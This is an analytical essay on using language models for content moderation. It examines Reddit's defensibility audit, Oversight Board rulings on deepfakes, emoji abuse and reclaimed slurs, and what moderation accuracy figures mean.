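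Large platforms could also lose a way to find unclear rules. When several reviewers at Facebook judged the same post, the company could use their disagreements to see where a rule was unclear. A single model gives only one answer, so it produces no disagreements to examine. Platforms could adapt the procedure behind CoPE by judging each post under two wordings of the policy, or with two models, and sending the posts with conflicting answers to people. This would cost more, and it would miss any gap in the policy that both wordings or both models fill in the same way. It also requires people with the time and authority to decide what the rule should mean. Meta said in March that it planned to strengthen its in-house team of policy specialists. The employees who spoke to the Guardian in November described teams too small to keep up.

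## How can a wrong decision be told from a different reading of the rule?

Meta's claim that language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people depends on what Meta counts as a mistake. Companies usually have people judge a sample of posts, treat those judgments as correct, and count the system's disagreements with them as mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a language model may label posts for a policy only after its labels come close enough to those of policy specialists and to the majority vote of three reviewers.

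A majority vote always produces an answer, and a 2–1 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. If the rule is clear, the outvoted reviewer probably made a mistake. If the rule supports both outcomes, that reviewer may have read it as carefully as the other two, and a system that agrees with the minority is marked wrong for a decision the rule allows.

Moderators can easily read the same rule differently on Reddit, where volunteers write and enforce rules for communities called subreddits on top of the platform-wide ones. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) reports that in October 2026, moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit about open source software, barred any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". Commenters asked whether that included the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers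 accept code written with AI assistance. Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers* reports that a moderator said the kernel would pass the basic criteria, but that moderators would have to use their own judgment about which projects were obviously the work of AI. Two conscientious moderators could decide differently on a post about the kernel, and a test that accepts only one answer would record a mistake by one of them.

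### Grading a decision against the rules

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, propose a different test. Both work at Reddit. They argue that when rules allow more than one outcome, scoring a model against human labels mixes up model errors, differences between moderators and ambiguity in the rules. They ask instead whether one can derive the decision from the written rules and the community's past decisions, without adding any premise of one's own. Each decision gets one of three levels:

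- **Robustly defensible:** an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Indefensible:** no explicit rule authorises the decision, or the post complies with the rule cited against it, or the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules don't contain.

They then calculate two figures for any set of *N* decisions:

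defensibility index = (robustly or plausibly defensible decisions) / *N*

ambiguity index = (decisions for which the rules would also support the opposite) / *N*

Their targets are a defensibility index of at least 0.90 and an ambiguity index of at most 0.15. The ambiguity index is meant to measure what Hart called the penumbra.

A language model does the grading. This audit model receives the post, the rules, past decisions and the proposed decision, and it fills in a form in a fixed order. It must cite a rule before it gives a level, so that the level rests on some actual text. Suppose a moderation model wants to approve a post in r/opensource that announces a new version of the Linux kernel. An audit could go like this (the run is invented, but the rule is real):

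1. *Reasoning.* People write and answer for the kernel's code, and AI tools help with some of it, so the kernel is not "made by AI" in the ordinary sense.
2. *Rule cited.* The ban on projects that use AI or are made by it.
3. *Weight of precedent.* Low, because the rule is new.
4. *Inverse check.* Could the same rules support removing the post? Yes, because they don't specify how much AI assistance is too much.
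5. *Level.* Plausibly defensible.

If the moderation model had proposed removal, the audit should have given the same level. Neither decision would count as an error.

The requirement to cite a rule also matters because the same removal can be wrong under one rule but allowed under another. One r/opensource user has maintained a package for nine years without any AI in it. Removing a post about it under the AI ban would be indefensible. But the user is the package's only contributor, and the new rules also require "subjectively 3+" contributors, so moderators could remove the post under that rule.

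### What the audit found

O'Herlihy and Català audited more than 193,000 decisions that a model had made about past Reddit content. None took effect on the site. The table shows results for a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities and for a sample of 19,899 that overrepresents contested cases by design.

| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
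| Defensibility index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Posts the model wrongly left up, by the human labels, where its decision was defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The model looks poor when judged by agreement with people, but good when judged by whether its decisions are defensible under the rules. In the contested sample, 6,760 of its decisions differed from people's. The audit model classed only 1,311 of these (19.4%) as indefensible, meaning they were errors under the rules, and the other 5,449 as defensible.

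The top two rows are not directly comparable because F1 gives no credit for posts that the model and the moderators both approved. If moderators remove 50 of 1,000 posts and the model also removes 50, with 23 in common, F1 is 46%, yet they agree on 946 posts. In the contested sample, the model and people disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 cases, so they agreed about 66% of the time. The gap between that figure and the defensibility index is 21 percentage points, which is still large but well below the 33 points that O'Herlihy and Català report. They don't give simple agreement for the random sample, where the gap of 46.6 points could shrink even more.

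The ambiguity index also needs a correction. When O'Herlihy and Català reran the random sample at other settings, the audit model returned yes on the inverse check for 86–90% of the decisions it had labeled indefensible. These cases aren't really ambiguous, because if no rule supports removing a post, the rules support only leaving it up. They add about 7 points to the index in the random sample. The reruns also produced an index of 22–23% instead of 18.3%, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. Allowing for both, the rules seem to support either outcome in roughly 11% to 16% of decisions. That is less than the headline figure but still a lot of posts on a site of Reddit's size.

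The 5,449 defensible disagreements are also of two kinds. In some, the written rules were ambiguous and supported both decisions, while in others they supported only the model's, and the moderator had applied an unwritten norm. O'Herlihy and Català don't say how many there were of each. If indefensible decisions inflate the ambiguity index in the contested sample as they do in the random one, at most about 2,700 of the disagreements can be ambiguous. Moderators would then have departed from their own written rules in at least half of the 5,449.

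A strict reader of the rules would side with the model in those cases. But subreddit moderators usually write the rules they enforce, so their decisions are good evidence of what they meant. Neumann and colleagues count "contextual interpretation of broader community values" as part of moderation. If moderators keep removing posts that their text allows, the text may be what needs correcting. (They don't always agree among themselves either. One r/opensource moderator learned of the new rules from notifications and objected to the one that sends non-English speakers elsewhere.)

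Agreement between the moderation model and human moderators is still some evidence that a decision is defensible. In the study, the audit model classed as indefensible 19.4% of the decisions on which the two disagreed and roughly 9% of those on which they agreed. That 9% amounts to about 1,200 decisions, nearly half of all the decisions the audit model rejected. Either moderators often broke their own rules or the audit model was often wrong.

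### Can a language model judge what is defensible?

A decision is "plausibly defensible" if the rules could "reasonably" support it, and no derivation can settle what is reasonable. O'Herlihy and Català replace one judge's opinion about the post with another judge's opinion about the decision. This can be an improvement, because the new question separates problems that the old one did not distinguish, but the reliability of the answer still depends on the judge.

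The audit model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The design calls for two separate models, but according to an appendix, the same Gemini model both made and audited the decisions when the researchers calibrated their method on the contested sample. The researchers argue that if the audit model simply favoured the moderation model, the defensibility index would be low. This is backwards, because favouritism would raise the index, and the index is high.

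The audit model is also shown the decision it checks. A model asked to get from the rules to a given outcome will probably reach it more often than a model asked which outcome follows from the rules. The inverse check only partly corrects for this, because the model answers it after arguing for the proposed decision. It would be better to run the audit once for each outcome, or to have a reader judge the post without seeing any decision.

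Another experiment tested how steady the audit model's verdicts were. The researchers took 100 contested cases, half chosen because the verdict had already flipped, and audited each one 1,000 times. Even at the least random setting, the model judged 44 cases indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs. Its reported confidence in its output stayed at 0.95 to 0.99 even when it reversed itself, so it can't be used to identify the doubtful cases. O'Herlihy and Català argue that ambiguous rules cause most of this instability, since the unsteady cases were still less steady than the others at ten times the randomness. This suggests that some cases are inherently harder for this model, but not whether the rules or the model's limits make them hard.

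As a more independent check, the researchers had 121 people rate 30 cases. The ratings correlated with the audit model's levels at 0.66. This is encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to show whether the audit works equally well for different violations, such as harassment and spam, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

Their employer benefits if four out of five apparent errors turn out not to be errors. But outsiders could hardly have assembled this data, and the paper discloses most of what readers need to criticise it.

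### When people and models disagree

Work from outside Reddit supports the claim that some disagreements have no clearly right answer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the policy of Bluesky, a social network that puts labels such as "rude" or "porn" on posts. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both scored an F1 of 0.92, but they disagreed about some of the posts. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions.

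Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 when two researchers labelled the whole benchmark. The two tasks differed slightly, but the drop suggests that the models disagreed mostly where people find the policy unclear.

In some disagreements, the judges clearly favored one model's decision. When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", they preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of cases. When the dispute was between "rude" and "safe", the judges agreed with each other on the better decision only 40% of the time. These judges were researchers, and professional moderators might have agreed more.

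Moderators also disagree in practice. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial ones. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same content. Many of these disputes began with a crude keyword filter, so the figure doesn't measure how ambiguous the rules are. One filter had the string "tren" on its list for banned transgender topics and so caught the word "entrenched", which no reading of any rule supports.

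Alipour and colleagues also asked language models to predict the moderators' final decisions from the comment and the community's rules. Llama 70B, the best of them, scored 0.61 when human moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51 when they had, which is close to guessing. (The "correct" answer was whatever a moderator did last, and moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience.)

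Even 0.61 is a poor score for undisputed cases, and missing context probably explains part of it. Almost 40% of the comments were logged because moderators had acted on a whole thread. Missing context is a problem for the Reddit audit too. A moderator who knows the thread may have a good reason, under the written rule, to remove a comment that looks harmless by itself. An audit model that sees only the comment would class a wrong approval as defensible.

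Models can give conflicting answers for reasons other than ambiguity in the rule, as Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) show in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained a classifier for toxic text 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model.

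For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 versions gave opposite answers. That share depends on the number of versions compared. Any two versions disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, so a company that switched from one to another would change about one decision in twelve on texts like these, which came from datasets designed to be difficult. The versions disagreed more often on texts that had also divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed on texts where the annotators were unanimous. Those texts were clear to people, so some of the versions were wrong.

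Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who flips coins. The comparison fits the choice between versions of the model, since nobody has a reason to choose one over another. But once a company deploys a version, that choice applies to every similar post until the company retrains the model.

### Adding detail to a rule

The strongest evidence that the Reddit audit measures something about rules comes from an experiment in r/AskReddit, where users post questions for others to answer. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and have versions at three lengths: a list of titles (such as "No questions seeking professional advice"), a sidebar with brief descriptions, and a wiki with exceptions and worked examples. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions under each version.

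| Version of the rules | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index | Ambiguity index, removals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| Titles and descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full wiki | 98.1% | 7.4% | 10.2% |

The ambiguity index fell by 10.8 percentage points while the defensibility index barely changed. More detail mostly turned plausibly defensible decisions into robustly defensible ones. Removals changed the most because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, whereas an approval only requires that the content breaks no rule.

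If the audit model's judgments had depended only on its own preferences, the text should have made no difference. Perhaps a longer text also makes the model more confident simply because it has more to quote. Running the audit with additional text that did not settle any of the cases would have tested this.

The descriptions and exceptions settle questions that the titles leave open, so O'Herlihy and Català aren't quite right to describe the three versions as the same rules at different levels of detail.

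Most of the gain came from the short descriptions, which cut the index by 9.4 points. The whole wiki cut it by only another 1.4, with no further gain for removals. Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules helped, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. But when they asked Gemma and Qwen to cite the policy behind their decisions on the labelled posts, each model left about half of its 177 rules uncited. According to Willner, human reviewers also work from a few pages of a long policy.

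### Elastic rules and a gate for automation

O'Herlihy and Català do not think Reddit's communities should write everything down. They defend ambiguity as a deliberate feature of rules based on principles, because such rules can cover new situations without constant rewriting and leave room for human judgment. They add that overly specific rules can create loopholes.

Large platforms have generally chosen rigid rules over elastic ones. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the policies written for front-line teams as "black and white codes". A few moderators who wrote an elastic rule and know their community can apply it well, but a company with thousands of contractors can't rely on them all to interpret it the same way.

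The case for flexible rules assumes that a person will interpret them. The moderator who announced the r/opensource ban said there was no "objective" way to implement it, and the moderators wrote it to leave removals to their own discretion. If a model enforces that rule, the model decides what to remove, and users get an unpredictable rule without the human judgment that was supposed to justify it.

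O'Herlihy and Català therefore propose automating a community's decisions only if its defensibility index is at least 0.90 and its ambiguity index is at most 0.15, based on at least 25 audited decisions. People would handle the rest. In a simulation on 270 communities, 78.6% of decisions qualified for automation. Raising the required defensibility index from 0.85 to 0.90 excluded no additional communities, so in practice the ambiguity limit determined which communities qualified.

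The paper reports that the gate reduces risk by 64.9%, but the same sentence gives the share of indefensible decisions as falling from 5.66% to 2.72%, a reduction of 52%. The larger figure seems to measure the drop in the total number of indefensible automated decisions, starting from a rate of about 6.1%, because the results for the stricter and looser gates in the paper's table all fit that calculation. That total falls partly because the software makes fewer decisions. Excluding the same share of communities at random would reduce it by about 23%.

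The gate screens communities rather than individual posts, so it lets some ambiguous posts through. Communities that passed still had an ambiguity index of 7.7%. With only 25 decisions audited per community, one whose true ambiguity index is 20% would meet the limit by luck about 23% of the time. A platform could fix this by auditing more decisions per community, and it could send individual ambiguous posts to people even in communities that pass.

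At the time of the paper, Reddit had not deployed the framework. It has since tested a different tool, Rules Hub, in over 700 communities. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), the tool judges whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rules, and moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. A model that judges posts by a rule's intent has more room for interpretation than one that must derive its decision from the rule's text. Moderators who turn on automatic removal are deciding that their rule is clear enough for it, and they have no ambiguity index to consult.

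### What an accuracy figure can mean

Suppose a rule supports either outcome for a share *a* of posts, and a system never makes a decision that the rule forbids. If it matches the human labels on half of the ambiguous posts, its measured accuracy is

1 − *a*/2.

When *a* is 15%, a system that makes no errors scores 92.5%. It can score higher only by learning which readings the labellers prefer. Another system that scores 97% may have learned more of those preferences without following the rule any better.

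The same problem affects comparisons such as Meta's. Suppose ordinary reviewers disagree with the experienced reviewers' labels 100 times, 60 times because they broke a clear rule and 40 times because they read an ambiguous one differently. A model that avoids 13 of the 60 is counted as making 13% fewer mistakes, and so is a model that repeats all 60 but matches the experienced reviewers' reading in 13 of the other 40 cases. Only the first model breaks the written rules less often, though Meta may reasonably want both improvements, since users benefit when a platform applies one reading consistently.

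An accuracy figure measures correctness on posts where careful readers, working separately, agree on what the rule requires. Companies could report accuracy for those posts alone and publish the share on which the readers split. For the split posts, it is more useful to report how often the system removes them. If it removes nine in ten, even though the rule could equally be read as allowing them, users learn the platform's policy on those posts and can argue about whether it is a good one.

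## What do automated systems do with content the rules did not foresee?

The Reddit audit graded decisions that a model had made. On a large platform, a post can also stay up because software ranked it too low for review and nobody compared it with the rule. Several cases the Oversight Board decided in 2026 began this way. They concern content that the rules' drafters did not have in mind or expected someone else to flag.

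### Fabricated video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. The words over it were "Live now" and a garbled phrase about Haifa, an Israeli city. The page had 161,000 followers, and the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video got more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's decision on the case.

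Meta's misinformation rule covered realistic fabricated videos. Meta removes a false claim if "expert partners have determined" that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. Meta "may" label a realistic fabricated video that does not meet that standard but creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. Users must disclose when a realistic video is digitally made or altered.

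Meta's labeling rules made little provision for users who do not disclose their use of AI. Meta can label still images automatically because many image generators embed a marker in the file. But a video gets the ordinary "AI Info" label only if the person posting it discloses the AI or Meta's policy team intervenes. Only that team applies the stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", and it has to learn about the video first.

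Six users reported the video nine times, but Meta's software did not prioritize it for human review. On the same day, a misinformation classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers. They did not review it, which was not unusual, since Meta sends them more than they can check. The news agency AFP rated a very similar TikTok video as false. Meta copies such ratings to identical and nearly identical posts, but the Oversight Board thinks the added text may have prevented a match.

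So nobody at Meta decided that the video should go without a label. Any other undisclosed video that reached neither a fact-checker nor the policy team would also go unlabelled without anyone deciding that it should. Weeks later, the Board found several more versions of the video on Meta's platforms, all unlabelled.

Meta's experts did not examine the video until the Board selected the case in November. They found no violation, partly because no outside partner had flagged it. This follows the letter of a rule that calls for an expert partner's determination, but it treats the lack of a finding as a finding of no risk. The Board agreed that the video was unlikely to lead to violence but objected that Meta had not assessed the risk at all. Many of the Trusted Partners, the independent organisations that warn Meta about emerging dangers, had also told the Board that the company was responding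 to them less. The delay had kept the video from being labelled, and Meta then cited it as a reason not to add a label, saying too much time had passed for one to be relevant.

In March 2026 the Board ruled that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, but the video was already down. The Board's questions had prompted Meta to investigate the page and disable three administrators' accounts, for reasons that included a false identity and engagement abuse. Disabling the accounts took down the page and the video. The Board also asked for a separate rule on AI-generated content, but Meta declined to write one, according to Mansour in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

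The next two cases concern deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and another user reported the post as bullying, and both appealed when it stayed up. No person at Meta reviewed the post at either stage.

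The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* lists the reasons Meta gave once the Board had selected the case. Meta said that the councillor is a public figure, so the ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not protect her, and that the sentence accuses some refugees of rape, not refugees in general. It also said that no Trusted Partner had flagged the video, and that the video needed no label because it was satirical, had little engagement and did not appear during an election or crisis. The video had stayed up until then because of its place in a review queue, not because of any of these readings, some of which are arguable.

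The Board itself could not agree on a reading, which suggests that the text left the question open. In September 2026, a majority found that the video accused refugees as a group and ordered Meta to remove it as hateful conduct. A minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed opinions. If the video had not been hateful, most members would have wanted Meta to apply a "High Risk AI" label, some would have preferred the milder "AI Info" label, and others would still have wanted it removed.

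The Board ruled the same day on a video of a young Muslim woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. The altered footage shows her announcing her appointment to an official health role, then exercising and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) notes that commenters ridiculed her weight and her hijab.

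The ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" applies to private individuals like her, but Meta told the Board that it covers only changes to how a person looks, such as the face or body, and not invented actions. The victim also has to report the post herself, and here another user had reported it. The councillor had reported her own video, but the ban excluded her as a public figure. Since Meta both wrote the rule and explained it this way, the narrow reading is the company's own policy.

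That reading did not decide the original report either, because Meta closed both the report and the later appeal automatically, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. In an earlier case about an explicit AI image of an Indian public figure, the report closed automatically because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and the appeal then closed automatically too, according to the Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*. For the person who reports a post, the result is the same as if a reviewer had studied it and found nothing wrong.

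The Board found that the campaigner video broke the existing bullying rule. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports that the Board also wanted Meta to extend the definition of manipulated imagery to cover words and actions that a private person never said or did.

### Emojis as racist abuse

Users can also give an old symbol a meaning that the drafters never considered. Meta had considered the best-documented recent example, though, which is monkey emojis aimed at Black people. Its hateful conduct rule bans comparing Black people to apes, in words or pictures, and its enforcement guidance lists the monkey emoji among those that may make such a comparison. The usage was not new, either. A study of tweets to footballers in 2020 found emojis in 29% of the racially abusive ones.

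The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. In Brazil, a Facebook user posted a film scene in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men Barcelona and Real Madrid, added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned the scene with a monkey emoji. In Ireland, an Instagram user commented on a video condemning racism, using monkey emojis in place of the words "Black people" and looking forward to trouble on the streets.

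Meta's classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless. The Irish comment was in English, but the classifier could not confidently identify its language and took no action. Seventy-four people reported the two posts. On appeal, human reviewers left both up. Meta later found that a fault in its tools had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

Since the written rule covered both posts and Meta agreed that they broke it, these were errors under the test for policymaking by interpretation. But the posts were hard for software to judge. The Board looked at a year of public posts with the monkey emoji, taking the 150 with the most engagement on each of Facebook and Instagram. Most were videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. Where the emoji appeared in discussions of Black people, some users meant it as abuse, some were describing racism they had seen, and some appeared to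 be Black people joking about themselves. The emoji alone often doesn't show which use is meant, so a system has to weigh it together with the picture, the caption and the post it answers. A classifier tends to miss a new usage until people have labelled enough examples of it.

Meta's settings are harder to classify as an error. The company told the Board that its classifiers prioritise removing only explicit hateful conduct, to limit wrongful removals. Since January 2025 it has also generally waited for a report from a user or a Trusted Partner before removing such posts, with exceptions for places in crisis. But according to the introduction to the Community Standards, Meta may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context makes the violation reasonably clear. In practice, an implicit comparison stays up unless somebody reports it and a reviewer understands it. Meta chose this arrangement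 knowingly, and users could not learn of it from the hateful conduct rule.

The arrangement can also reinforce itself, because the classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. If Meta used these two posts as training data before the Board intervened, the classifier would have learned to classify them as acceptable.

Language models are much better than classifiers at working out what a meme means, but when the Board asked, Meta was using them to give a second opinion mainly on posts already flagged for removal. They played no part in these two cases. Such a check can keep a harmless post up but will not catch a hateful one that the classifier has passed. In its April 2026 reply, *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta said that more advanced AI would adapt better to code words and changing emoji meanings. It also plans to add that AI's decisions to the classifiers' training data.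 The classifiers could then learn the AI's interpretation of a new symbol before anyone on the policy team has considered it.

### Words that depend on the speaker

Linguists call a slur reclaimed when the group it was used against now uses it with pride or affection. Meta's exception for slurs covers reclaimed slurs if the speaker's intention is clear.

In September 2025, an Instagram user in Brazil posted nine images about the love stories of older lesbians, whom she called grandmothers. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a word for lesbians that Meta lists as a slur. One of the two included a phrase that The Advocate translates as "Every lesbian is powerful". Meta removed a different image, which did not contain the word. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* does not specify whether software or a reviewer made the decision. Meta restored the image after the Board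 raised the case.

An earlier case shows how a written exception can become nearly impossible to use. In January 2025, an Argentine user posted a political poem across eight images. Meta's software flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and a reviewer removed it. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* explains that the reviewer could see only that image. Meta also tells reviewers not to guess at a speaker's intention, though they may consider one that is clear "on the face of the content". Little about the user's intention was clear from one image out of eight. The fourth image repeated one of the slurs but stayed up because the software had not flagged it.

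*Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), from the Oversight Board, describes five more removals, four of which involved posts in languages other than English. In one, an Ecuadorian called a friend "cholo", which can be an insult or a term of affection. In another, an Indian user told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name contains a caste term that Meta treats as a slur. Meta reversed all five decisions.

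Meta conceded that all of these removals were mistakes, so they are poor examples of a disputed reading. They do show that the default depends on the type of content. When the meaning is in doubt, a post with a listed slur comes down, because the exception requires a clear intention, but a post with an implicit emoji or an undisclosed deepfake stays up. A Brazilian lesbian therefore had to make her meaning clear to keep her post up, while the man in Ireland could keep his up because its meaning was unclear to software.

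Language models at least read the words around a slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well they use that context on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three English slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the uses as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

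Chance and Chang ran the posts through eight language-model systems. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Google's older Perspective API served as a baseline. Across all three slurs, agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Nearly every score for the n-word was below zero, and the highest was Llama 3.1's 0.04. Results for the f-word depended on the model family. As a group, the systems built for moderation did no better than the general-purpose ones.

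WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. This result should be read cautiously because its developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang had to treat its "harmful" flag as meaning "derogatory". Llama Guard 3's result is more telling because it often flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word, even though its definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly use of a slur does not do. ShieldGemma's policy forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so it could support either flagging or allowing a reclaimed slur.

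Chance and Chang repeated the test with definitions in the prompt to tell the models what "reclaimed" means. Labels from GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma moved closer to the community's, while those from Llama 3.1 and WildChat moved further away. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 have fixed outputs that the new prompt could not change. The explanations changed much more consistently across models. Models had previously mentioned features of the posts, such as emojis, hashtags or a playful tone. After the definitions were added, they repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and even used the vocabulary of reclamation to justify calling a post derogatory.

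Five systems also had to classify each use of the slur into one of eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm or discussion of the word itself. The table gives the share they got right.

| System | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% |
| Omni-Moderation | 30% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23% | 30% |
| WildChat | 28% | 5% |

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions. This comparison is partly a judgment because the two changes have no common scale, and some of the improvements in the labels were large. For example, ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. But the sentence lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and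 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it worked rather like a higher threshold for flagging posts. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have produced an F1 score of about 0.74.

Unlike the first prompt, the second also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this information about the author, which platforms often lack, rather than from the definitions.

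The tested models date from about 2024, and 300 posts are a small sample. Current models would probably score higher, since newer ones did well on Bluesky's labels in the test by Majumdar and colleagues, though that test did not cover reclaimed slurs. But if a post contains no clue about who is speaking, even a better model's classification is a guess, and the platform has to decide which classification to favor.

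### Leaving a post up as policy

Failing to act on a whole category of content can amount to a policy, even if missing a single post by bad luck does not. Meta could fairly say that it gets far more reports than people can read, and that a police force does not legalise theft by leaving most bicycle thefts uninvestigated. But if the police investigated only when the thief came forward, cyclists would reasonably conclude that the policy on theft had changed. Meta's labelling of AI video comes close to this because it relies heavily on uploaders to disclose that they used AI.

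The labelling arrangement meets the first three conditions of the test. The rule provides only that Meta "may" add a label, and the practice covers undisclosed video as a class. The practice has also lasted, since the Board described the problem in an earlier decision about an alleged audio recording from Iraqi Kurdistan and nothing had changed by the Haifa case. The arrangement fails the fourth condition because Meta knew that its software could not label video by itself and kept relying on users to disclose, so the policy is now the company's own.

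Leaving doubtful posts up may well be a good policy. It protects speech, and the Board agreed that Meta should not have removed the Haifa video. But in these cases it left the councillor, the campaigner and the people compared to monkeys worse off, and they had little chance to argue against it. A user whose post is removed can dispute the rule Meta has to cite, but someone whose report expires in a queue has no reading of a rule to dispute. Meta gave its reasons about satire and "some refugees" only because the Board picked that video out of all the others.

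In September, the Board recommended that Meta prioritise likely AI content for review when users report it. This would have helped the councillor only if Meta's software had identified her video as AI-generated. As of the Haifa decision in March, Meta could automatically identify AI-generated content only in still images.

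## How much say does the Oversight Board have over what Meta's rules mean?

In September 2026, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the fake video of the Scottish councillor, and Meta agreed, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The Board also recommended that Meta review likely AI content sooner, but Meta is free to refuse that recommendation. The Board makes the final decision on the posts it reviews, but it influences how Meta applies the same rule to other posts mostly through recommendations.

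In a letter that Facebook (2019) published before the Board took its first case, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that companies like his should not be making so many important decisions about speech on their own, and that each of the Board's decisions would be "binding, even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees with it".

### Members, money and cases

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows 11 to 40 members, who can serve up to three three-year terms. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then picked the other founding members with them. The Board now proposes its own new members. It had 21 members at the end of 2025, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its report on its first five years.

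A trust pays for the Board. Meta appoints the trustees and funds the trust with money it can't take back. The trustees formally appoint Board members and can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), people who posted or reported something and lost their appeal at Meta have 15 days to ask the Board for a review. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. A committee of members chooses which cases to take, guided by the Board's *Strategic Priorities*, which include automation, elections and hate speech. A panel of five, including at least one member from the region the post mainly affects, then decides in private. The whole Board sees the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. Selection and decision can each take about 90 days, but the Board must finish an urgent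 case within 30. The Board does not review private messages, WhatsApp or spam.

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, 33% more than the year before, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. It issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. A third of the appeals came from the United States and Canada, and only 7% from Central and South Asia, which includes India, one of Meta's largest markets.

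In 31 of the 65 decisions, Meta had already conceded its mistake. In these "summary decisions," the Board explains what went wrong without having to settle a dispute over the rule. The Board's overturn rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because these 31 automatically count as reversals and the Board doesn't pick its other cases at random.

The Board had issued more than 200 binding rulings by May 2026, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), which cites Engadget.

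### What a ruling obliges Meta to do

The charter empowers the Board to interpret the Community Standards in light of Meta's stated values and requires it to pay particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression. These sources can conflict. Meta's removal of the 7 October hostage video followed its policy at the time, but the Board overturned the removal and supported restoring the video behind a warning screen. The Board can therefore set a rule aside for a single post, not just choose between permissible readings of it.

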